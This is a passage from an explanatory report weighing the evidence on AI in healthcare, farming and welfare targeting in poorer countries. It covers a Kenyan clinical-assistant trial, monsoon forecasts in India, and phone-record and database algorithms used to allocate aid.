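| Most favourable | 13 fewer | 5,200 fewer |
| Central estimate | 5 fewer | 2,000 fewer |
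| Least favourable | 1 more | 400 more |

The researchers conclude that a large benefit is unlikely. That is true in absolute terms, because there were only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients to prevent. But the trial's results don't rule out that the assistant could prevent nearly half of them, which would be a major success for any medical intervention.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A standard calculation using their assumptions suggests that detecting a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 15 would take more than 30,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in these events would take over 100,000 patients. In Michigan Public's report, Bilal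 Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The researchers call the tool safe in the trial's abstract, and independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out rare harms. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such case among 4,693 patients.

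The model costs about four cents per patient, though, so even a small benefit would be cheap. If the central estimate were right, each failure prevented would cost about $8 in model fees. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. These figures exclude the medical record software, the computers and the coaching, and the World Bank warns that AI companies are currently charging less than their costs to win customers. A ministry could reasonably gamble on such a cheap tool, but the trial did not establish whether the benefit exists.

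### Why better decisions may not help patients

The family physicians also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, and again the notes were better with the tool. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the notes. These improvements probably helped some patients, but the trial may have missed the benefit for several reasons.

Most people who visit a clinic get better whatever the clinician does, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This would also explain why reviewers in the first study found treatment errors in half of all visits, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold counts as an error and contributes to drug resistance, but the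 patient recovers anyway. Patients may even prefer inappropriate medicines. In the first study, 7.9% of those who received them sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

Fourteen days is also too short to show the main benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, which is preventing heart attacks and strokes years later. Longer follow-up might still not have shown much benefit here, because officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. They also prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as officers without the tool (76% and 79%).

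Officers often didn't fully follow the advice. The physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of the cases, the physicians considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

The comparison group was also unusually good. Before Penda used any language model, it had a system of automatic reminders for common conditions. Within a year of that system's launch, alongside other improvements, officers' compliance with national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Many of the officers without AI Consult had probably used it before, because the trial started in the same network four days after the first study ended. In that study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, a sign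 that clinicians learned from the tool. If some of them joined the comparison group, they may have brought better habits.

Another possible explanation is that the decisions improved less than the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) was better designed to test this. The study involved 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later scored both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested patients for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia. The model never influenced anyone's treatment, so the study couldn't measure whether its advice helped patients recover faster.

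The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. This casts some doubt on the Kenyan findings on quality, which also depend on physicians reading notes, because a plan can be fuller and more coherent without suiting the patient any better.

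Laboratory tests were part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues had told the model about local conditions, an obvious fix for tools like the World Bank's Nigerian example, which copied rich countries' testing habits. They wrote and piloted instructions meant to avoid excessive testing, but the model's advice still led health workers to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. It also led them to drop some unnecessary malaria tests. Overall, the changes didn't significantly increase the number of cases found.

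The health workers did not filter out the bad advice either. The model made almost four recommendations per patient, and its suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones. AI Consult's main safeguard is also to keep a human in charge, which works only if that person can tell good advice from bad. This is hardest for the less trained workers whom such tools are supposed to help most.

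The Nigerian study also has weaknesses. It is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and because some plans were mislabelled, the doctors' ratings cover only 491 of the 660 patients. Health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so the cases were harder than usual for them. The tool was also simpler than Penda's, and the clinics had nothing like Penda's months of coaching.

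### What newer models could change

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and has since replaced with much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to reason better.

How much a stronger model would help depends on what limited the tool. In Kenya, the physicians already considered more than nine in ten red alerts appropriate, so better advice may matter less than getting officers to act on it, though a stronger model might still catch problems that GPT-4o missed. There is more room for improvement in Nigeria, where much of the advice was unhelpful, but a better model would still have only the information the health worker typed. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part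 of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

Some developers want to solve the information problem by letting the AI listen to the consultation. The World Bank cites a study in Rwanda that tried this and found nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. Models that reason at length before answering may also be too slow for a busy clinic, and Penda preferred quick answers for that reason.

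The Kenyan and Nigerian studies did not test the largest promise of the development framing, which is wider access to care. AI Consult needs a trained clinician, a computer and a reliable connection, so it can only improve care for people who have already reached a clinic. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who had no part in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI may have its biggest effect on access, either by drafting notes so that clinicians can see more patients or by dealing with patients directly. Those uses could help far more people, but they would also remove some of the human checks that made AI Consult look safe.

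Researchers also don't know how well such a tool would work in rural public clinics, which have fewer staff and no quality team. It could help more there, because there are more mistakes to catch, or less, because staff may not have time to read the alerts. The long-term effect on clinicians' skills is uncertain too. Penda's officers seemed to learn from the alerts, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on AI for years could erode clinicians' judgement.

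### How little evidence there is

The shortage of good evidence goes well beyond language models. The World Bank's reviewers found 17 useful studies among 9,762, or 0.2%. The bank's caption overstates the problem by describing this as the share of all articles on AI in health care that measure effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. The reviewers had already excluded studies of specialist hospital care and studies from places with ample resources, so a good trial of cancer screening in Sweden, for example, wouldn't have counted. The figure is still alarming for a health minister in a poor country, who has 17 studies to go on for all kinds of frontline tools combined.

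The World Bank describes language models in frontline care as "not yet a priority", based partly on the Kenyan and Nigerian studies. The World Bank economist Anja Sautmann co-wrote both the Nigerian study and the count, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

The bank is more confident about AI that reads medical images. Low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists, so without software, often nobody reads the image. The diabetic eye disease tool that rejected nurses' photographs shows that such systems can fail too. But in Bangladesh, AI screening for the same disease let clinics screen 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate result from AI were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral than those who waited for a person to grade the image.

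These are measured successes, though they don't show that anyone kept their sight as a result. They are easier to achieve than anything AI Consult attempted, because the software answers a single question and gives the patient something that was otherwise missing or late. A general assistant like AI Consult has to improve thousands of different decisions that clinicians already make.

Even a proven imaging tool isn't always worth buying. A health technology assessment by the Indian government found that software for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists in clinics in Maharashtra. At mobile health camps in Nigeria, adding similar software to symptom checks found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. The results differed largely because the Indian clinics already took X-rays, while the Nigerian camps needed portable machines as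 well as software licences.

Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency and Nairobi County approved the first AI Consult study. But when the researchers prepared the later trial, the national medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided the tool was outside its remit. A clinic chain could therefore install a similar tool without the regulator's review, and would have to watch for rare harms itself. Penda has a system for reporting safety problems and staff who review the reports. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, so oversight has to continue after a tool is in use.

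## Agriculture: AI weather forecasts and farm advice in India

A weather forecast is easier to judge than a clinical assistant because it makes one prediction, which can later be checked against the actual weather. The World Bank lists better forecasts for farmers among the gains from AI that are already visible. Much of the evidence comes from India. In a randomized trial in the state of Telangana, a monsoon forecast changed how farmers planted and improved their families' living standards. That forecast didn't come from AI, but in 2025 the Indian government sent AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

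### Why the arrival date matters

About 80% of Telangana's yearly rain falls between June and September. The monsoon usually arrives in early or mid June, but it can easily come two or three weeks earlier or later. Farmers have to choose their crops and buy seed and fertiliser before they know when it will arrive. An early monsoon gives a longer growing season, which helps cotton, a cash crop, more than rice, the main food crop. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate that when the rains come three weeks late, farmers harvest 2.7–4.5% less rice and 6.9–11.5% less cotton from the same land.

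A made-up example shows why a forecast can help whether the news is good or bad. Suppose a farmer can plant cotton on all her land, which costs a lot up front, or plant rice on part of it and do some paid work elsewhere. Her income after costs would be:

| | Early rains | Late rains |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton on all the land | $800 | −$200 |
| Rice on part of the land, plus paid work | $400 | $250 |

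If she expects early rains, she plans to grow cotton. A correct forecast of late rains is bad news, but it lets her switch to rice and earn $250 instead of losing $200. Her neighbour expects late rains and plans to grow rice. A correct forecast of early rains lets him switch to cotton and earn $800 instead of $400. The forecast is worth $450 to her and $400 to him, but it would be worth nothing to a farmer who already expected the rains at the right time.

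### The trial in Telangana

In 2022, the economist Fiona Burlig and her colleagues randomly divided 250 Telangana villages into three groups. They offered a monsoon forecast to farmers in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in 50. The other 100 villages got neither. About 1,240 households took part, all in places with little irrigation, where farmers depend most on rain.

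The researchers first asked each farmer to spread ten beans across a calendar to show when they thought the monsoon might arrive. Some farmers expected it up to four weeks earlier than others did.

In May, staff working with ICRISAT, a respected crop research institute, visited the farmers to offer them the forecast, and later repeated it by text message. It correctly predicted that rain would start between 11 and 19 June, pause until about 29 June and then continue. Because this start date was average, the forecast was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the earliest rains and good news for the third who had expected the latest.

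Two weeks later, farmers' expectations in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the predicted date than those in the control villages. An earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), compares farmers' choices with those of control farmers who had similar expectations. "Uncertain" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| | Bad news | Good news |
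|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | 22% less | 21% more |
| Farm spending | About 10% less (uncertain) | 31% more |
| Farm profit | $400 less (uncertain) | $65 less (uncertain) |
| Overall welfare, in standard deviations | 0.14 higher | 0.05 higher (uncertain) |

Farmers who got good news were also 33% more likely to plant cash crops, while those whose expectations already matched the forecast changed little, as the theory predicts.

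The effect on incomes was less clear. In early July, heavy floods hit parts of Telangana. Farmers who had received good news lost about $200 more in crops than similar farmers without the forecast, because they had planted more valuable crops. Among farmers who escaped the floods, good news raised farm profit by about $500, but that estimate is very imprecise.

Bad news didn't raise measured income as it did in the example above. Farmers who cut back had lower farm profits even where there was no flooding, and their profits from side businesses rose by only about $80. One possible reason is that the rains were decent, so farmers who ignored the risk of a later monsoon weren't hurt by it. But the farmers who received bad news had the largest rise in overall welfare, a measure that combines consumption, assets, livestock, and savings minus debts. That gain is consistent with the researchers'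 expectation that farmers would benefit by moving money out of farming, but the trial doesn't show clearly where it came from.

Among all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7% and the welfare measure by 0.06 standard deviations. The welfare gain is barely statistically significant. The World Bank describes it as more than half the benefit of a large irrigation scheme. That comparison is rough because the irrigation figure, 0.11, comes from a different study that built its welfare measure from different components. But the forecast costs far less than an irrigation scheme, so even a modest benefit could make it worthwhile.

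The trial's design was strong. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and lost contact with few households. But the results come from a single season, in which the forecast was right and the monsoon was close to average. The World Bank also helped fund the trial.

### How the trial became evidence for AI

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced the forecast using a method described in 2016. The method searches climate data from the months before the monsoon for statistical "tipping points" that precede the rains in a particular region. This is conventional statistics, not machine learning, the learning from examples that today's AI relies on. The boundary is blurry, but a definition of AI broad enough to include the Potsdam method would also include much of ordinary statistics, so the trial would provide little evidence about the new technology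 that governments are being urged to adopt.

In its chapter on public services, the World Bank describes AI weather and flood forecasting, then cites the Telangana trial as demonstrating "the value of these public goods". *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026), an account of the World Bank's report by the Indian news agency IANS, goes further and credits the trial's results to "an AI weather forecasting system". It reports that some farmers raised spending by as much as a third, while others had net savings of up to $560. The Indian website of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, later carried a version in which some farmers *reduced* costs by as much as a third after a favourable forecast, the reverse of the trial's finding.

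The rise of a third matches the 31% increase in spending among farmers who got good news. The $560 is harder to interpret. It may refer to what Burlig and colleagues call "net savings", which is what a household has saved minus what it owes. A reader would probably take it to mean money farmers avoided spending. Burlig and colleagues describe the estimated rise in net savings across all farmers who received forecasts as imprecise.

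The $560 figure is also large, since it would be more than half of the roughly $1,000 in farm profit that comparable farmers made without the forecast. Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), an evidence review by a University of Chicago group, lists four other randomized trials that found gains from weather forecasts, ranging from $5 to $141 per farmer. Phrases such as "up to $560" also describe the group that did best, so they give a finance minister little information about the average farmer.

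The trial is relevant to a report about AI because farmers benefit from accurate information whatever method produced it. The Potsdam institute offers forecasts for only three parts of India. Farmers elsewhere should benefit from AI forecasts if these are as accurate and as early, and if farmers believe them.

### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

The India Meteorological Department's usual monsoon forecast predicts when the rains will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. It comes only about two weeks ahead, and the date in Kerala is almost useless for predicting when the rains will arrive elsewhere. The government's 2025 programme therefore offered most farmers their first useful forecast of when the monsoon would reach their own area.

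Conventional forecasting programs solve equations that describe how air, heat and water move, while AI weather models learn mainly from records of past weather. Training an AI model takes a lot of computing power, but the World Bank notes that a laptop may be enough to run it. This makes AI forecasting attractive to countries that can't afford a supercomputer.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers chose models for the project, which India's agriculture ministry led. They tested six AI weather models on how well they predicted the monsoon's arrival in different parts of India. The final system combined two of them, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian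 farmers adapt to climate change*, the team also used the meteorological department's historical rainfall data, partly to correct the models' errors. The system gave probabilities for when the rains would start, up to 30 days ahead. In the World Bank's terms, India was adapting AI that others had built.

The team had to decide what counts as the start of the monsoon. A farmer who sows after the first heavy shower can lose the seed if a dry spell follows. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) describes their definition:

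- There must be a run of five wet days with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that area.
- No ten-day dry spell may follow within the next 30 days.
- The monsoon must already have reached Kerala, because farmers in focus groups didn't regard rain in April or May as part of it.

Each forecast covers a square more than 200 km across, so it can still be wrong for an individual village.

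Precision Development (2025), a non-profit, led the design of the text messages and tested them with farmers. The ministry's programme reached 13 states. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) highlights a two-week dry spell that the AI forecast predicted 15 days ahead, during an unusually delayed monsoon. The forecast was useful, but one success chosen by a company whose model was involved is weak evidence that the forecasts are reliable.

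The tests of the six models are better evidence. They identified forecasts with "skill", meaning they were more accurate than a simple reference such as the average date in past years. A forecast with skill can still often be wrong. The Potsdam forecast was within a week of the right date in 37 of 50 past years, although much of that record comes from applying the method retrospectively to earlier seasons.

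Google credits the programme with helping farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops. But the 38 million figure counts the people reached and doesn't show how many read the message, believed it or earned more because of it. No evaluation of the effect on harvests or incomes seems to have been published. The 2026 season could be a tougher test because forecasters warned that El Niño might reduce the rains, but farmers were still harvesting that year's crops in early October.

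The Telangana trial doesn't show how farmers would respond to forecasts texted by a ministry. Farmers in the trial got a personal visit arranged through an institute they trusted, along with a leaflet showing how often past forecasts had been right, and more than 85% accepted the offer. Only about 7% of them had been getting information about the coming season from the government, so a text message from a ministry may influence them less. The ministry could test this by sending the forecasts to some randomly chosen districts a year before others, though it would have to justify making the rest wait.

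### What a wrong forecast costs

The earlier example can show how much a forecast's accuracy matters. Suppose the farmer thinks early and late rains are equally likely. Without a forecast, she does better planting rice, which earns an average of $325 a year, than cotton, which earns $300. With a perfect forecast, she would average $525.

Now suppose the forecast is right 73% of the time, as the Potsdam method was from 1965 to 2015, and is equally reliable for early and late rains. If she always follows it, she averages about $410, which is still better than having no forecast. But in about one year in seven, she plants cotton and the rains come late, leaving her $450 worse off than if she had ignored the forecast. A family without savings might not be able to wait for good years to make up for that loss.

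Farmers bear nearly all of this cost, and few have insurance. The national crop insurance scheme no longer operated in Telangana at the time of the trial, and fewer than 1% of farmers in the trial had heard of rainfall insurance. The researchers' own insurance paid up to about $190 if the monsoon was at least 30 days late, and farmers with this insurance invested more. But no village in the trial got both insurance and the forecast, so the results don't show whether combining them would make it safer to act on a forecast.

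Sending one forecast to 38 million people also creates risks that a small trial can't reveal. If the forecast is wrong, many farmers lose money in the same season. If it is right and they all plant cotton, the price may fall and reduce their gains. Probabilities convey the uncertainty better than a single date, but farmers still have to decide what to do with a 60% chance of early rain.

### Farm-advice chatbots

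Farmers also need advice on problems such as pests and poor soil. The World Bank says that India has about one government farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, while the national guideline is one per 750 to 1,100 across most of the country. But the World Bank also counts about 120,000 advisers. At that ratio, India would have 600 million farmers, far more than it does. The shortage is probably smaller than the ratio suggests, or many of those advisers don't work directly with farmers. The advice is also often designed for an average farm in an average year.

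Chatbots that use large language models can answer an individual farmer's question by voice in the farmer's own language, and some can examine a photo of a diseased plant. The best-known Indian example is Kisan e-Mitra, which the agriculture ministry launched in September 2023 and upgraded with more advanced AI in February 2024. It works in 11 Indian languages and handled about 2.7 million queries in the 186 days after the upgrade.

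Those queries to Kisan e-Mitra were about a government scheme that pays farmers income support, not about farming. The World Bank says this, and concludes only that farmers are willing to use a chatbot that meets a real need. IANS nevertheless reports that AI in India is "answering millions of agricultural queries". The query count comes from a blog post by Wadhwani AI, a non-profit that develops AI tools, and doesn't measure how many answers were right.

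The evidence for chatbots that give farming advice is thin. Users of Virtual Agronomist, which operates in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of their neighbours. The World Bank warns that the farmers who sign up may be more skilled or better supplied to begin with, so the tool may account for only part of the difference.

The randomized trials that the bank cites tested simpler technology. Ama Krushi, a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha, sent farmers advice for as little as $0.15 per farmer a year. A 2025 evaluation found that it improved harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The bank groups Ama Krushi with phone and recorded-voice services and says the service added AI later, so, as in Telangana, much of the benefit may have come from older technology.

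The World Bank expects chatbots to cut costs by perhaps another factor of ten, citing an OpenAI web page about Digital Green, the non-profit that developed the advice chatbot Farmer.Chat. It also cites a study of Farmer.Chat as evidence that expert checking improves a chatbot's answers and that farmers trust advice more when it comes from verified sources. The bank gives no error rate for any of these chatbots, so its claim that the question is "no longer whether generative AI can deliver the right advice" is premature.

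Language models sometimes invent plausible answers, which can be dangerous when a farmer asks how much pesticide to use. A mixture that is too strong can poison the person spraying it and contaminate the land, and one that is too weak can fail to protect the crop. Advice that is sound in one place can also do harm elsewhere. The World Bank gives the example of guidance that suits Kenya's Rift Valley but could do damage on the river plains of Bihar, in India.

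Developers have three main ways to reduce these errors:

- They can have the software look up trusted documents first and instruct the model to answer from them, although a model can still misread a document.
- They can try to provoke dangerous answers before launch and fix what they find.
- They can have experts check difficult or risky answers.

Expert checking would be hard to scale. Kisan e-Mitra handled about 14,500 questions a day, and reviewing even a tenth of them would take a large team.

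Farmers may not catch the mistakes, since even the trained health workers in the Nigerian study struggled to. Knowing their own fields may help them reject obviously unsuitable advice, but few could spot a wrong chemical dose. If the advice ruins a harvest, a family that eats what it grows may go hungry, and it is often unclear who is responsible. The World Bank asks whether the blame for a flawed government algorithm should fall on its developer, the company that sold it, the agency that bought it or the official who used it, but doesn't settle on an answer.

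### Who gets left out

In developing countries, text messages and voice calls reach more people than apps because many more people have a basic phone than a smartphone. Voice calls also help people who can't read. But the service has to understand the farmer's language. Kisan e-Mitra supports 11 languages, half of the 22 listed in India's constitution, which omits many smaller ones.

Women farmers may get worse advice even when they have a phone, and the World Bank recommends that developers check for this before launch. It also expects personalised advice to rely on government registers of farmers, land and crops. Tenants, and women who farm land registered in a husband's name, could be missing from those registers and get only generic advice.

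Governments may not be able to rely on neighbours to pass forecasts on to people without phones. In Telangana, almost two-thirds of farmers got information about the coming season from others in their village. But Burlig and colleagues found no sign that the forecast had changed the expectations of farmers in the forecast villages who hadn't received it themselves. The news might spread further once a forecast has earned a reputation over several years.

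Rwanda's government sends trained "digital ambassadors" into rural communities to help people use online services, and they have taught nearly 42,000 people. Similar helpers could bring forecasts and advice to farmers who can't be reached by phone, but paying them would use up some of the money that chatbots are supposed to save.

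## Government services: algorithms that decide who receives aid

Few governments can afford to help everyone who is poor, so they have to choose who receives aid. Rich countries mostly rely on income records. In poorer countries, many people farm or work informally, and the government has no record of what they earn. Census data may also be old or missing. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years.

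Governments commonly use an asset survey, called a proxy means test, to decide who receives aid. Staff visit every home, note things like the roof material, the number of rooms and whether the family has a fridge, and use them to estimate how much the family spends. Because these surveys are slow and expensive, some governments have tried AI, which can use data that phone companies and ministries already hold.

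### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 300 are poor, and the government has money to aid exactly 300. The exclusion error is the share of poor households that the programme leaves out. If 150 places go to households that aren't poor, 150 poor households miss out, and the exclusion error is 50%.

| | Poor households reached | Poor households left out | Exclusion error | Households sorted correctly |
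|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect list | 300 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Half the places go to the wrong households | 150 | 150 | 50% | 70% |
| Names drawn at random | 90 | 210 | 70% | 58% |

A lottery would reach 90 poor households by luck, so a tool with an exclusion error of 65% would be barely better than chance. The last column shows why a supplier's claim of "70% accuracy" means little. Most households aren't poor, so leaving them out raises a tool's accuracy even if it misses half of the poor households.

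### Togo: estimating poverty from phone records

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, went into lockdown soon after its first COVID-19 cases in March 2020. On 8 April the government launched Novissi, a cash programme named after the Ewé word for solidarity. The government had no register of poor households, so it used the occupations listed on the voter roll to identify and pay informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. People signed up on a basic phone and received mobile money, about $20 a month for men and $22.50 for women. The programme paid around 510,000 people in this phase.

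The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from GiveDirectly, a non-profit that gives cash to poor people. There was enough money for 29% of those who signed up in the chosen areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to pick them in four steps:

1. Other researchers had already used machine learning to estimate the wealth of every 2.4 km square of Togo from satellite images. The team averaged these estimates to rank the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the programme covered the poorest 100.
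2. In September 2020, interviewers phoned 8,915 people in rural areas and asked about their possessions and circumstances. The team used the answers to estimate what each person spent per day.
3. With these people's consent, the team matched the estimates to their phone records. The records show when and from which phone mast someone called, for how long, and how they used mobile data and mobile money, but not what they said. A machine learning model found which of roughly 1,000 statistics about phone use went with low spending.
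4. The model then estimated the poverty of every mobile subscriber in the country who had used their phone recently. Those with the lowest scores in the 100 cantons could receive payments if they signed up.

The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing the poorest 29%, for the rural programme and a hypothetical national one. The table gives the exclusion errors.

| Method | Rural programme | Imaginary national programme |
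|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Asset survey (not possible in 2020) | No data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

A model based on phone records identified 141 of every 300 poor people in the rural areas, compared with 117 for the best geographic rule the government was considering. But it still missed more than half, and an up-to-date national register would have allowed a much better choice of recipients. Nationally, even the simple rule of paying farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model.

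The figures are approximate. The phone survey didn't measure spending, so the rural column uses an asset-based estimate instead, which nationally explains only about half of the variation in spending. The asset survey's 37% is also a best case, because the researchers built and tested it on the same data, and asset surveys used in practice become less accurate with age. The phone model also became less accurate. With data about 18 months old, its precision (the share of chosen people who are poor) fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as it had gained over geographic targeting.

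The algorithm never assessed many poor people because they hadn't registered. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of those who tried failed. Successful applicants needed four attempts on average. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did, although people could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone. The researchers found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they checked only households with phone records, so the result doesn't cover women who had no phone.

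### Bangladesh: cheaper but less accurate

Novissi raised hopes that phone records could permanently replace asset surveys. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test, in which two of the Novissi researchers took part. In 2023, GiveDirectly and the Bangladeshi government gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, in the south. The programme was meant for the poorest 21%.

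The researchers asked 5,006 households what they spent, then tested three methods of finding the poorest. The phone model used 1,578 statistics from the records of all four mobile operators. The asset survey used 45 facts about each household. In 180 neighbourhoods, groups of 12 to 25 residents met and ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. The team trained the phone and asset models on a random three-quarters of the households and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times.

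| Method | Poor households found | Exclusion error | Benefit compared with perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset survey | 52% | 48% | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | 68% | 45.1% |
| Neighbourhood meetings | 26% | 74% | 38.8% |
| Random choice | 21% | 79% | 32.6% |

The last column assumes a $5 million budget and subtracts the cost of each method. It also counts an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer family.

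The World Bank concludes that the phone method "arguably failed in Bangladesh" and isn't yet a solution for identifying poor people. It reports that only 45% of households thought the method was fair, but not how many thought the asset survey was.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues are more positive because they also look at cost. Screening 100,000 households would cost about $178,000 with an asset survey and $47,000 with phone records. With a $5 million budget, each chosen family would get $229 after an asset survey or $236 after screening by phone records, and the extra $7 can't make up for choosing the wrong families. But Bangladesh has 41 million households, and its national cash programmes have budgets of $10–300 million. At $4 per household, the typical cost of an asset survey in earlier research, surveying every household would cost $164 million, more than the budget of a $100 million programme.

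The researchers estimate that phone records would be the best choice in Bangladesh for programmes with less than $4 to spend per household screened, or less than $15 if surveys cost the typical amount. Worldwide, they might suit up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. This assumes that phone companies provide the data at little cost and that governments would keep screening every household, when they could instead survey only the poorest areas.

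So the two countries' results differ less than the World Bank's contrast between success and failure suggests. When the researchers reran the comparison with national data from Togo, the asset survey won there too, finding 63% of the poor compared with 50% for phone records. The gap was wider in Bangladesh, for several reasons:

- Cox's Bazar is a small area where most people are similarly poor, so it is harder to tell households apart. The phone model probably also lost its best clue. In Togo, statistics about where people made calls predicted spending almost as well as the full set did, but in Cox's Bazar a household's location revealed little about its poverty.
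- The Togo comparison left out households that had no phone records. In Bangladesh, the researchers counted them and put them last in line, which affected 6% of households.
- Togo had money for 29% of people and Bangladesh for 21%. A smaller share is harder to hit, and even a random draw would find fewer of the poor.

Togo and Bangladesh also had different alternatives to phone records. Togo couldn't send surveyors to people's homes during the pandemic, so it had to choose between phone records and cruder rules. In Bangladesh, surveyors could visit a household for about $1.25, which made the phone model's mistakes much harder to justify.

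The neighbourhood meetings may have done worst partly because residents had a different idea of who needed help. Residents were more likely than the phone model or the asset survey to choose widows and widowers, even at the same level of spending. Some of what the researchers count as error could be reasonable disagreement about what poverty means.

### Telangana: matching records to remove people

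The Indian state of Telangana, where the monsoon forecast trial took place, also has a system for finding people who claim benefits they aren't entitled to. The system, Samagra Vedika, links records from as many as 30 government databases. The company Posidex Technologies built it for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state tried it on food rations the same year, and by 2018 was using it for most welfare schemes.

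A ration card lets a poor family buy rice for about one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40. Families lose their entitlement if they earn too much, own a four-wheeled vehicle, or include someone with a regular job or a business such as a shop. To check this, the software must match each person's entries across databases, even though clerks spell names and addresses differently. Amnesty International (2024) explains that the technique, called entity resolution, first discards pairs of records that obviously don't match. It then scores the remaining pairs on the similarity of details such as name, address and date of birth, and groups the records that seem to belong to one person.

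*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation published with Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The Samagra Vedika algorithm matched her late husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials had cancelled the family's ration card in 2016, and in 2021 they rejected the renewal application because of the car. With help from a charity, Bee traced the car's real owner. The officials admitted the mistake but then said her family earned too much, which the journalists say was untrue. She still had no card in January 2024.

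Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, at first claiming that all of them were fraudulent. It isn't clear how many families lost their cards because of the Samagra Vedika system, or how many were ineligible. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) blames the technology for arbitrarily deleting 2 million cards, which goes well beyond the evidence.

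The activist SQ Masood challenged the cancellations in Telangana's High Court, and when it refused to hear the case, he went to India's Supreme Court. In April 2022, the Supreme Court ordered officials to make field checks of all 1.9 million ration cards cancelled since 2016. According to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000), the judges said the state should have been more careful before cancelling them.

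By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied to have their cancelled cards rechecked. Officials had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The journalists conclude that the state had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figure covers only families who applied. The rate across all cancelled cards could be lower, because families who knew they were ineligible had less reason to apply. It could also be higher, because some eligible families may have moved away or given up, and officials may have wrongly turned others down again. Some of the approved families may also have qualified only because they became poorer after losing their cards. If officials approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back.

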